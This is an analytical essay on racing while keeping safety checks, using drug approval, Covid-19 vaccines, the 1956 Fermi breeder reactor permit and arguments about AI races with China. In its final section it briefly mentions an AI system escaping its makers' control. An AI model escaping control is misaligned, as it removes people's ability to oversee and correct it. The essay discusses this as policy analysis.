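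The law may not have caused the whole decline. Peltzman compared the United States with Britain. In 1960 and 1961 the American flow of new drugs was 1.13 times the British one, and from 1966 to 1971 it was 0.52 times. This steep relative fall supports him. But the American flow fell further than the ratio did, which implies that Britain was also introducing fewer new drugs, perhaps by a quarter. Peltzman thought British firms were holding back because they needed the American market. Britain had also tightened its own checks after thalidomide, and the easier discoveries may have been running out. The evidence fits a large effect of the law better than no effect, but the estimated size depends a good deal on assumptions.

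Congress later tried to shorten the part of the delay that the FDA itself caused. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in exchange for accepting deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. In the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline ran into safety problems more often than others, though FDA staff disputed their data. Both findings may be right, because extra reviewers can speed up reviews without making them less thorough, while a deadline may tempt officials to end a review too early.

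### How strict the test should be

In most trials, a drug passes if a useless one would have had at most a 2.5 per cent chance of doing as well. The threshold is the same for fatal and mild diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what threshold would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones.

Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the harm of the disease (*c*₂), and approving a useless one exposes them to side effects (*c*₁). Montazerhodjat and Lo measured both harms on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Using national figures on deaths and disability, they put pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer at 0.05. They used 0.07 for the side effects of every drug and gave each drug an even chance of working. A longer trial produces fewer errors, but it puts more volunteers on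 a drug that may not work and keeps everyone else waiting.

A trial's result can be expressed as a score. Useless drugs score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and drugs that work score *d* on average, where *d* grows with the number of patients. For a trial of a given size, the pass mark that minimises expected harm is then

*d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*.

If the two errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the two averages. The pass mark falls as the disease gets worse. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has about 1,000 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.8. Rejecting a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one, so the pass mark is about 0.6, compared with 1.96 under the usual rule, and more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. For prostate cancer, the pass mark is about 2.25, and only 1.2 per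 cent of useless drugs would pass.

In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 paper, the best threshold was looser than 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. These results give qualified support to the charge that the FDA is too cautious.

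The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern, because the even chance of success and the single figure for side effects are both guesses. If a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs passed, companies would also find it profitable to test more of them, and doctors would then know less about the drugs they were prescribing. But how much proof a regulator should demand still depends on what people suffer while they wait.

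### Faster trials to keep up with China

Since 2025 the case for speed has rested increasingly on national rivalry. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, reported that China was close to dominating the field and that the United States had about three years to act. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* quotes the commission's warning of "a setback from which we may never recover".

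In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut review to one or two months for companies whose work served national priorities. A year later its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), published *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early trials. It reports that China overtook the United States in its share of phase 1 trials in 2021 and in the total number of registered trials in 2024. In the autumn the FDA launched a pilot program that pairs companies with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In October HHS was considering ending the traditional system of trial phases, according to Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*. The industry's main lobby group proposed its own seven-part plan in November.

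China does seem to be faster. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* says that a phase 1 trial takes an average of seven months in China and 17 or more in the United States, and costs 32 to 52 per cent less in China. But the FDA's decision on whether a trial may start accounts for little of the gap, as HHS describes the American 30-day rule as comparable to the Chinese and Australian ones. Before the 30 days begin, companies take an average of 380 days from asking for a preliminary meeting with the FDA to filing their application, partly because they run tests that nobody requires at that stage. HHS partly blames the FDA for this because it has not made its requirements clear. Afterwards, ethics reviews and contract negotiations can add as much as 13 months.

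So companies and regulators could save time without lowering any standard. Clearer instructions and a single ethics review for a trial at many hospitals would save some of it, and HHS proposes both. Companies will also have to reduce the delays they cause themselves, as *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) argues. HHS cites a finding that companies could have avoided 45 per cent of the changes they made to trial plans after submitting them. Government can cause delays in other ways too. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that after the commission finished its report, the administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff.

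Some of China's speed does come from looser checks. For certain advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, an interested researcher with funding can begin a trial there under more flexible rules, and HHS concedes that this weakens oversight and quality control. Australia lets some trials start after a simple notification, as Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) explains, though companies still need approval to sell there.

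HHS's plan also covers the evidence a drug needs before it can be sold. In draft guidance, the FDA says that many drugs can qualify with one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence, where it traditionally expected two trials. At the usual statistical threshold, an ineffective drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The confirmatory evidence has to make up the difference, and how well it does so will vary from drug to drug.

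Competition with China is a poor argument for this second kind of change. A Chinese company must satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States, so a lower standard of proof helps it as much as its American rivals. HHS itself cites a projection that Chinese firms' drugs will make up 35 per cent of FDA approvals by 2040. Competition is a better argument for easing permission to start trials, because a country that makes permission quick and cheap can attract the research, along with the investment and expertise that follow. There may be good reasons to accept a single trial, such as the suffering of patients who have no treatment.

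The stakes also differ from those in an arms race, because a cancer drug discovered in Shanghai works just as well in Chicago. According to HHS, more than half of all new drugs still launch first in the United States. A country could reasonably worry about relying on a rival for medicines in a crisis, or about the military uses of biotechnology. Domestic factories, stockpiles and defence research address those worries more directly than faster reviews of ordinary medicines.

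### What makes a drug easy to test

Drug approval works as well as it does partly because drugs are well suited to testing. In their calculation, Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each patient responds independently of the others, that a second group goes without the drug for comparison, and that researchers can measure the outcome. These assumptions are roughly true of most medicines. A pill that poisons a volunteer does not harm people who haven't taken it, so researchers can begin with a few dozen people and limit the damage if they are wrong. The pill that a pharmacy sells is also chemically the same as the one in the trial.

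Even for drugs, testing before sale fails when the harm depends on how people behave outside the trial. The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995 on evidence that it relieved pain. Trials of that kind could reveal little about what would happen once doctors wrote millions of prescriptions and users learnt to crush the tablets.

Other technologies fit the pattern less well. An engineered virus can spread from the first person exposed to it. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to count in a trial, so nuclear regulators have to rely on calculations and tests of the parts. Proposals to copy drug approval for AI face the difficulty that software can change the day after its approval, and that some users will deliberately search for harmful uses its testers missed. In 1937, inspectors recovered most of the elixir by following the sales records to the bottles, but they could not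 recover a virus or a copied file that way.

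## Racing while keeping the safety check: Covid-19 vaccines and civil nuclear power

A government that wants to win a race can pay for speed and still require approval before release. The United States tried this with nuclear power stations in the 1950s and with Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. In both cases officials spent public money to get ahead of foreign rivals, while the law required an authority to accept evidence of safety before the public faced the risk. The safety check for vaccines remained largely intact, but the one for nuclear power did not, mainly because the agency responsible for it also had to make sure that companies built reactors.

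### Buying time with money

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and by the summer several countries were competing to have the first vaccine. In June the Chinese military approved a vaccine made by CanSino for its own troops, before it had been tested in a large trial. Kirill Dmitriev, who ran the state investment fund that financed the main Russian candidate, recalled how the Soviet launch of the first satellite had surprised the Americans in 1957 and predicted that "Russia will have got there first".

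President Trump had announced Operation Warp Speed in May. The health and defence departments ran it and aimed to have 300 million doses by January 2021. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years.

Much of the time it usually takes to develop a vaccine comes from pauses that protect the company's money more than they protect patients. A company finishes one phase of trials, studies the results and decides whether to pay for the next. It also delays building a large factory until approval looks likely, because it would lose heavily if the vaccine failed. Operation Warp Speed removed most of these pauses by making taxpayers bear the loss instead. The US government gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development, and in August 2020, when the company had just begun its large trial, agreed to pay it about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no US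 government money for development, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if the FDA allowed their use.

The trial phases also overlapped. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech ran all three phases under a single plan, moving on as soon as early results on dose and side effects allowed. Moderna also ran all three phases, injecting its first volunteer on 16 March and beginning its 30,000-person trial on 27 July.

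Taxpayers lost money on some of these advance purchases, which did not commit the FDA to authorising the vaccines. The US government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses of a vaccine that the FDA never authorised, and later gave doses away. The FDA also stopped AstraZeneca's American trial for almost seven weeks after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness, although the British trial resumed within a week.

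The epidemic itself saved time too. Researchers cannot tell how well a vaccine works until enough trial participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 43,500 people. Among those with no sign of earlier infection, 162 of the 18,325 people given the placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 of the 18,198 given the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases. In a trial of 3,000 people with the same infection rate, only about 13 people on the placebo would have fallen ill in that time, and researchers would have known far less about how well the vaccine worked. Because Pfizer's trial was so large and the virus so common, the company got an answer in under four months that might otherwise have taken years.

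### The demand for two months

The FDA had announced in June 2020 that a vaccine would have to prevent at least half of cases. It had not settled how long companies must watch for side effects before asking for emergency authorisation, which is faster than full approval. The length of this wait mattered politically because Trump was suggesting that a vaccine might arrive before the election on 3 November.

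There were reasons to doubt that the agency would hold firm. In March it had authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had praised, for Covid-19 patients, then withdrew the authorisation in June. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefit of treatment with recovered patients' blood plasma and had to apologise. The heads of nine vaccine companies were so worried about public trust that in September they pledged not to seek authorisation without a large trial.

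The FDA then decided to ask for a median of two months' follow-up, meaning that at least half of the participants had to be two months or more past their last dose. Most serious side effects of earlier vaccines had appeared within about six weeks. The wait would also show whether protection faded quickly. White House officials held up the guidance for about two weeks, until the FDA published the requirement on 6 October in papers for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump complained on Twitter of "just another political hit job".

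Pfizer had its first result on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up. The FDA's advisers discussed the evidence at a public meeting on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. It gave full approval only in August 2021, after at least six months' follow-up of many participants. The FDA therefore relaxed its ordinary rules during the race by first accepting a shorter follow-up, but it still required the efficacy trial.

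The German company CureVac's vaccine shows why large trials were worth running. It used the same general technology as Pfizer's and Moderna's and had encouraging early results. But its large trial, which reported in June 2021, found that it prevented only 48 per cent of cases, and the company withdrew it from review. A country that had chosen it on the early evidence would have been making a much weaker vaccine. Trials of this size could still miss very rare side effects. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients.

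### What the wait cost

By early December, more than 2,000 people a day were dying of Covid-19 in the United States. Alison Galvani and colleagues at Yale estimated in 2021 that vaccination had prevented about 279,000 American deaths by the end of June that year, or roughly 1,400 a day from the first injections. If the whole campaign could have started 11 days earlier, the time between Pfizer's first result and its application, it might have saved about 15,000 more people. Starting on the day of the first result, 32 days before the authorisation, might have saved about 45,000.

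These rough figures are probably too high, because doses were also scarce. Americans had received fewer than three million by the end of December, and earlier permission would have done little to increase production. Pfizer also needed some of those 11 days to finish its analysis. But the company had originally planned to look at its data after 32 cases, and if it hadn't dropped that step after talking to the FDA, it could perhaps have had a result in late October.

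The efficacy trial took much more time than the two-month rule added. In March 2020, some researchers proposed shortening it by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which would have put a small number of people at risk. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, an average of more than a million a month. With that many lives at stake, a government might spend almost any amount to start vaccinating a month earlier, but it would be a disaster to spend that first year distributing a vaccine that did not work.

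### Sputnik V

Russia registered its vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people. President Putin announced it as the world's first, and Russia's sovereign wealth fund named it Sputnik V. The American health secretary, Alex Azar, replied that "the point is not to be first with a vaccine". The large Russian trial began in September, too late for its results to inform the decision to register the vaccine.

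Sputnik V seems to have worked well. Denis Logunov and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in February 2021 that it had prevented 91.6 per cent of cases among about 20,000 participants. Enrico Bucci, a biologist who specialises in detecting research errors, and several colleagues pointed to identical values for different volunteers in the early trials and inconsistent numbers in the large one. The developers called these typing errors or misunderstandings but did not release the full data. Doctors in Hungary, which bought the vaccine, later found that it protected people about as well as Western vaccines. The World Health Organization and the European Union's medicines agency never approved it, partly because of problems at factories and missing information.

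Russia gained very little time by registering early. It had few doses before December 2020, so it began vaccinating the public only then, in the same month as Britain and the United States. By the end of June 2021, about 16 per cent of Russians had received a dose, compared with about 54 per cent of Americans. In a poll that the independent Levada Center published that March, 62 per cent of Russians did not want Sputnik V. The early registration cannot explain all of this reluctance, since many Russians already distrusted their government and its health service. But registering a vaccine without waiting for the evidence gives people another reason to refuse it.

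A foreign vaccine also did Americans no harm. If Russia had produced a working vaccine a month before the United States, the United States would have lost some prestige and perhaps some influence over countries that wanted doses, but it could have bought doses too. So this race put less pressure on the safety check than a weapons race would have. The race for nuclear power was also mostly about prestige and influence, which makes what happened to its safety check more surprising.

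### The nuclear power race of 1953

In 1953 the United States had atomic bombs but no nuclear power stations. Since 1946 the government had held a near monopoly on the technology through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose main work was making weapons. Thomas Murray, one of its five commissioners, warned in a speech that year of a "nuclear power race". He feared that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it offered them reactors first. Time magazine reported a further worry: Belgium and South Africa supplied uranium for the American weapons programme, and in return they wanted to know how to build power stations.

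Americans had no urgent need for electricity from nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), the regulator's official history, attributes the hurry to develop it largely to fear of falling behind other countries. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the National Security Council declared affordable nuclear power a goal of national importance in March 1953.

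The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making weapons, encourage a civil nuclear industry and protect the public from it. Walker describes these jobs as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Commissioner Willard Libby thought the greatest danger was that unnecessary regulation would end the industry before it got started.

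The Act required two permissions for each reactor. To get a construction permit, a company had to give the AEC "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant without undue risk. After building the plant, it needed a licence to load fuel and start up. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, examined each application before the commissioners decided. The AEC left some safety questions open at the first stage because designs were changing quickly and nobody yet knew enough to write general standards. This seems a sensible way to save time, since a reactor under construction contains no fuel and cannot irradiate anyone.

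The AEC offered companies free research and free use of government fuel, but few rushed to build reactors. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six experimental power plants, each of a different design. Their supporters argued that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, preferred to leave the work to private industry, and Congress narrowly rejected the bill. After that he was under great pressure to show that relying on private industry was producing reactors.

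### A breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. They later named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

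Engineers had little experience with breeder reactors. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), scientists were running a risky test on the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho in late November 1955, less than six weeks before the application. The chief scientist ordered the operator to stop the reactor, but the operator used the slower of two methods, and part of the core melted within about two seconds. Under some conditions, this reactor's chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter, whereas designers want heat to slow it down. The Detroit reactor was to be many times more powerful than the one in Idaho.

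The advisory committee told the AEC in June that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely on that site. It called for more experiments, and some members wanted a full prototype built in a remote place first. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was one of its optimists and expected experiments to settle the known problems. But he warned that new technologies always produce surprises, often in some "apparently trivial detail", and that the point of a prototype was to find them.

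Strauss had meanwhile testified before a congressional committee, whose chairman complained that the country was losing its lead. To prove that industry was making progress, Strauss said that the Detroit group would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. His agency, the AEC, had not yet decided whether to give the group a permit. The next day, Murray revealed the experts' doubts to the same committee while asking for more research money. When the governor of Michigan asked to see the experts' report, the AEC refused.

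The commissioners approved the permit in early August by a vote of three to one. The staff had recommended approval because the companies had agreed to run many of the tests the experts wanted. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would normally have waited until it was satisfied about safety, but he thought that waiting "might delay a very important program".

Murray, who had warned of the nuclear power race three years earlier, cast the only vote against the Detroit permit. He was also the only commissioner to support the Gore-Holifield bill. Holifield, who wanted six new reactors as fast as possible, asked President Eisenhower to have the permit withdrawn. Their opposition was partly political, since it was an election year, the Democrats favoured public power stations over private ones, and Murray and Strauss often clashed. It also made sense on its merits. Someone who believes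 that the country must learn quickly how to build reactors has a good reason to build prototypes far from cities, and the race gave no particular reason to put the first large breeder near Detroit.

### Who would refuse a finished reactor?

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit. They argued that the AEC had to settle the safety question before construction began. The case took almost five years, and the companies kept building throughout.

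An appeals court agreed with the unions in 1960, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that the Act allowed the AEC to put off its final judgment on safety until it licensed the reactor to operate. He reasoned that reactor technology was changing so fast that engineers might solve existing problems during construction. The companies were building at their own risk, he added, and the AEC could not consider their investment when it decided on the licence.

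Justice William Douglas, dissenting, did not believe it would work like that. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The company would want to save its investment, and no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive project that could not be used.

Even a regulator who feels no such pressure may judge a reactor more leniently once it is built. Suppose a reactor will produce electricity worth 120, costs 100 to build and carries an expected accident cost of 40. Before construction the project would lose 20, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits should refuse it. After construction the 100 is already spent and can't be recovered, so running the reactor brings a gain of 80 and the same regulator should approve it. A fixed safety standard avoids this problem because it leaves out the value of the electricity. The Act set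 such a standard, "adequate protection" of the public, but Douglas doubted that officials would apply it as strictly to a finished plant.

The Fermi reactor started up in 1963, ran at very low power for its first two years and then received a licence for high power. In October 1966, two of its fuel assemblies began to melt as operators were raising the power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi, Unit 1*, a zirconium plate at the bottom of the reactor had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. No abnormal amount of radiation escaped. Repairs took three years and nine months, and in 1972 the owners decided to close the plant.

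Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, traces the plate to a late design change. Designers worried that fuel from a melted core might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction, so they added metal cones to spread it out and put zirconium plates on top to protect the cones from the heat. A part meant to limit the effects of a meltdown therefore caused one. Some of the sodium leaving the core had been unusually hot in June and again in August, but workers suspected faulty instruments and restarted the reactor to check whether they were right.

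Brooks had warned about exactly this kind of surprise. A prototype might have revealed the problem, but only if it had the same late addition. Nobody was hurt, the operators had raised the power gradually, and the accident that most worried the experts, an explosion that broke open the containment building, never happened. Supporters of the AEC could fairly point to these facts, but one harmless accident is little evidence of whether the odds were acceptable in 1956, when the AEC admitted that it did not know them.

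### Removing the fear of being sued

Liability was also slowing the industry down. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, too little for a disaster near a city. The head of Consolidated Edison said his company would finish its plant outside New York but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on a reactor near Chicago. Economists would expect the prospect of ruinous damages to make large companies like these hesitate, because they had a great deal to lose.

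Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which provided another $500 million of government cover for each accident and capped the companies' liability at the total. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could estimate the possible damage. According to Walker, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry an unlimited commitment. The cap weakened liability as a safeguard, but Anderson, who was angry about the Detroit permit, used the same bill to strengthen public oversight. It made the advisory committee's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

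The government protected vaccine makers in a similar way in 2020. An emergency declaration under a 2005 law barred nearly all lawsuits over Covid-19 vaccines, and people with serious injuries had to apply to a federal fund instead. In both races, then, the government had to rely mostly on the approval process to ensure the caution that fear of paying damages might otherwise have encouraged.

### The promoter and the checker

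By the late 1960s the AEC was less concerned with competing with the Soviet Union than with the American utilities that were ordering dozens of large reactors. It still had to promote the industry it regulated. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about half while their workload grew roughly sevenfold. The AEC also moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to fast breeders, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

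In 1970 and 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling, the system that floods an overheating core with water, on a small model. About 90 per cent of the water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed a good deal from a real reactor, so the result did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised the agency. When the news came out, the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days. Walker thinks the agency took safety seriously throughout and usually set demanding standards. In his account, officials considered growth more urgent than safety, though not more important, and found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors.

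Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the promotion of nuclear power to a separate energy agency. Critics had long demanded this split, but President Nixon proposed a new agency because he wanted faster licensing during the oil crisis.

The FDA already had that separation in 2020. Other officials were responsible for producing a vaccine, and they could succeed even if the FDA rejected any one candidate. Peter Marks, who led the FDA's work on vaccines, had helped to plan Warp Speed but left it in May 2020 and went back to judging its products. Openness probably helped as well. The requirements for how well a vaccine had to work and how long the follow-up had to be were public before the results arrived, so an official who relaxed them would have had to do it openly. In the Detroit case, the AEC had no such figures and tried to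 keep its experts' doubts private.

The FDA's task was also easier. It could learn from a trial within months how well a vaccine worked, while the AEC could not learn from any experiment how often a large breeder reactor would fail. The vaccine companies wanted a trustworthy approval because they needed people to accept the injections. The FDA's mistakes over hydroxychloroquine and plasma show that a separate agency can still give way to political pressure. Separation made it easier for officials to resist the pressure to race, but we cannot tell from two cases how much of the difference it explains.

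President Trump revived the race argument for nuclear power in May 2025, when he signed four orders to speed up reactor construction. He noted that Russian and Chinese designs accounted for 87 per cent of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017, and he blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for ignoring the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of its caution. He told the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, to reconsider its basic assumptions about low doses of radiation, and to weigh nuclear power's benefits for the economy and national security alongside safety. A separate order set a target of at least three test reactors running by 4 July 2026, under the Energy Department's authority instead of the NRC's.

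Some of this is compatible with a strict check. Deadlines can force a slow agency to use its time better, and test reactors let engineers find surprises like the loose plate before a power station depends on the design. But telling the regulator to count the benefits of building more reactors gives it back part of the job that Congress took away in 1974. The order on test reactors goes further because the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's task of promoting nuclear power, now also decides whether those reactors are safe enough to start.

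## The "someone else will build it" objection, premise by premise

Commissioner Harold Vance voted for the Detroit reactor because waiting might delay an important programme. That is only part of an argument, since it leaves out what other countries would have done during the delay and how much that would have mattered. People who say that someone else will build a technology often leave the same gaps. In full, their argument has five premises:

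1. A rival will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. The rival will finish about as soon as we would.
3. The technology will be at least as dangerous in the rival's hands as in ours.
4. Our restraint will not change how the rival behaves.
5. Restraint will cost us something.

The conclusion is that we should not restrain ourselves.

"We" can mean a country, a company or a single engineer, and a premise that is true of one may be false of another. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the notes for a Cambridge course, has a section titled "If you don't do it, someone else might (or might not)".

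If a rival will build the technology just as soon and restraint will not change its behaviour, restraint achieves nothing. That removes a reason to hold back but gives no reason to build. A country with no use for the technology could accept this argument and still not build it. A country that would lose out by holding back has a selfish reason to build. If the technology would be much worse in the rival's hands, people in other countries may also want that country to build it.

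Even if a rival will build the technology whatever we do, building our own helps only if it matters who is first, or if having it lets us deter the rival or defend ourselves. That is plausible for missiles but less so for an AI system that might escape its makers' control, because a second such system adds to the danger.

So far the conclusion covers only development. It extends to internal use when that use produces the lead, as when a model helps design its successor. Extending it to unrestricted release requires different premises. The rival would have to release something just as dangerous about as soon, because a model kept inside a foreign defence ministry does not make it any safer for us to publish ours. Premise 3 also counts against release, because anyone who thinks the technology would be terrible in a rival's hands has a strong reason not to publish a file that the rival can download.

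### How much restraint gains

Suppose a technology will be dangerous from the day it appears until somebody finds a defence, 20 years from now. If we build it, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will appear in five years, which would leave 15 years of danger. If we refrain, there is a chance *q* that the rival will produce it anyway, *d* years later than we would have. On average, restraint then avoids

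(0.95 − *q*) × 15 + *q* × *d*

years of danger. The first part comes from the chance that restraint prevents the technology altogether, and the second from the delay if it doesn't. Against this gain we have to set the extra danger of a rival that has the technology to itself. The last column shows how much more dangerous each of those years would have to be, compared with years in which we had it too, to cancel the gain.

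| The rival | Chance it builds without us (*q*) | Delay (*d*) | Years of danger avoided | Extra danger that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is close behind us | 95% | 2 months | 0.16 | 1% |
| Is well behind us | 90% | 2 years | 2.55 | 22% |
| Is building mainly because we are | 60% | 5 years | 8.25 | 138% |

If the rival is close behind, a supporter of racing needs to show only that the rival is slightly more dangerous than we are. If the rival is building mainly because we are, its monopoly would have to be more than twice as dangerous. The argument about whose control would be safer therefore depends heavily on timing, which is hard to estimate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead in AI refers to, how large the lead is and how long it would last.

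The table uses invented numbers and gives every year equal weight. A delay is worth more if people use it to find the defence sooner. The calculation does not apply to a pre-release test that does not slow development, because the technology appears on the same date with or without the test.

### What the advocates want

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, made this argument in a June 2023 essay. He thought the greatest risk from AI was that China would dominate it and spread its own version around the world through phone networks, loans and consumer apps. Fortune (2023) quotes his conclusion: "We win, they lose." His argument relies mostly on the claim that AI would be worse if China controlled it.

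Andreessen's proposals go well beyond building AI. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted companies to develop it aggressively without government interference, and open-source models to spread without barriers. The open-source proposal is explained by his other worry, that large companies would exploit exaggerated fears of AI to get the government to protect them from competitors. Fear of China does not explain it, because China could download those models too.

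His partner Ben Horowitz links open models to the race more directly. According to the summary of a talk in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Chinese developers took over open-source AI while the United States kept its models closed. By the same account, secrecy was a delusion anyway because American laboratories employ so many Chinese nationals, and whoever supplies the models also spreads their values. This is a better argument for publishing weights, because it explains why withholding them might reduce American influence without keeping them from China. But withholding weights may still keep them from criminals and terrorist groups, even if a foreign intelligence service can steal them.

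Influence may not require publishing weights either. Anjney Midha, then a partner at the same firm, told Semafor (2025) that people everywhere would choose American AI as long as it was the best available, citing WhatsApp's popularity in India. WhatsApp became popular there without its owner giving away the code.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about openness in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a "decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis), so he wanted American laboratories to guard their weights and methods far more closely. He also thought that a comfortable lead would let the United States use some of that time to work on safety, and that a two-year lead would be much safer than a two-month one. This is an argument for building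 superintelligence and using it internally, but against releasing it without restrictions.

In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch don't assume that anyone can win for good. They distinguish definite races, such as a marathon, from indefinite ones, such as the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In an indefinite race no victory is permanent, but falling behind is dangerous at any time. They fear that if China drew level for a while but didn't expect that to last, Xi Jinping might attack Taiwan while he had the chance. They also argue that AI could make a country richer, and that the richer side won the Second World War by outproducing its enemies.

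The history that Prasad and Welch cite partly undermines their argument. They describe "temporal claustrophobia", the now-or-never feeling of leaders who expect their position to get worse. They mention that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected to become ever more dependent on the Americans. A growing American lead in AI might make Chinese leaders feel the same way. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if fears about AI's existential dangers become "overwhelming", so they do not think a race justifies everything.

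In a 2026 column for The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen answered "Not much" when asked what could stop AI or slow it down significantly. The standfirst of another of his columns there warned that the government might be tempted to apply the brakes but "our enemies won't". But in the closing paragraphs, which he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI would itself become the "bad guy", and he gave the Vietnam War as a reminder that the United States can do harm. He wanted fast development, but also prudent military purchasing and some of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s.

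### Making no difference

A scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory may say that somebody else would have taken it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises. Glover judged actions by their consequences, so he accepted that an action that really makes no difference is not wrong. But he thought people were often mistaken about whether their actions made a difference.

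Sometimes they compare their contribution with the whole problem, although a donation that will not end a famine may still save a life. They also sometimes count a tiny harm as no harm. Glover imagined 100 bandits robbing a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the food is gone. Glover held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one villager's lunch. An election is different because it has a sharp threshold, and extra votes for a candidate who has already won change nothing.

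The pace of a race seems more like the example of the beans than the example of the votes. If several companies each shorten the time available for safety research by a week, each is responsible for the week it removed, even if nobody would notice the difference. There may still be thresholds, such as the moment when a government decides that a rival is too close and starts a crash programme.

Small actions can also set off what Glover called spirals. A losing party loses more support because people see no point in voting for it, so a vote for a hopeless candidate can do some good. Similarly, one scientist's refusal might make it easier for colleagues to refuse.

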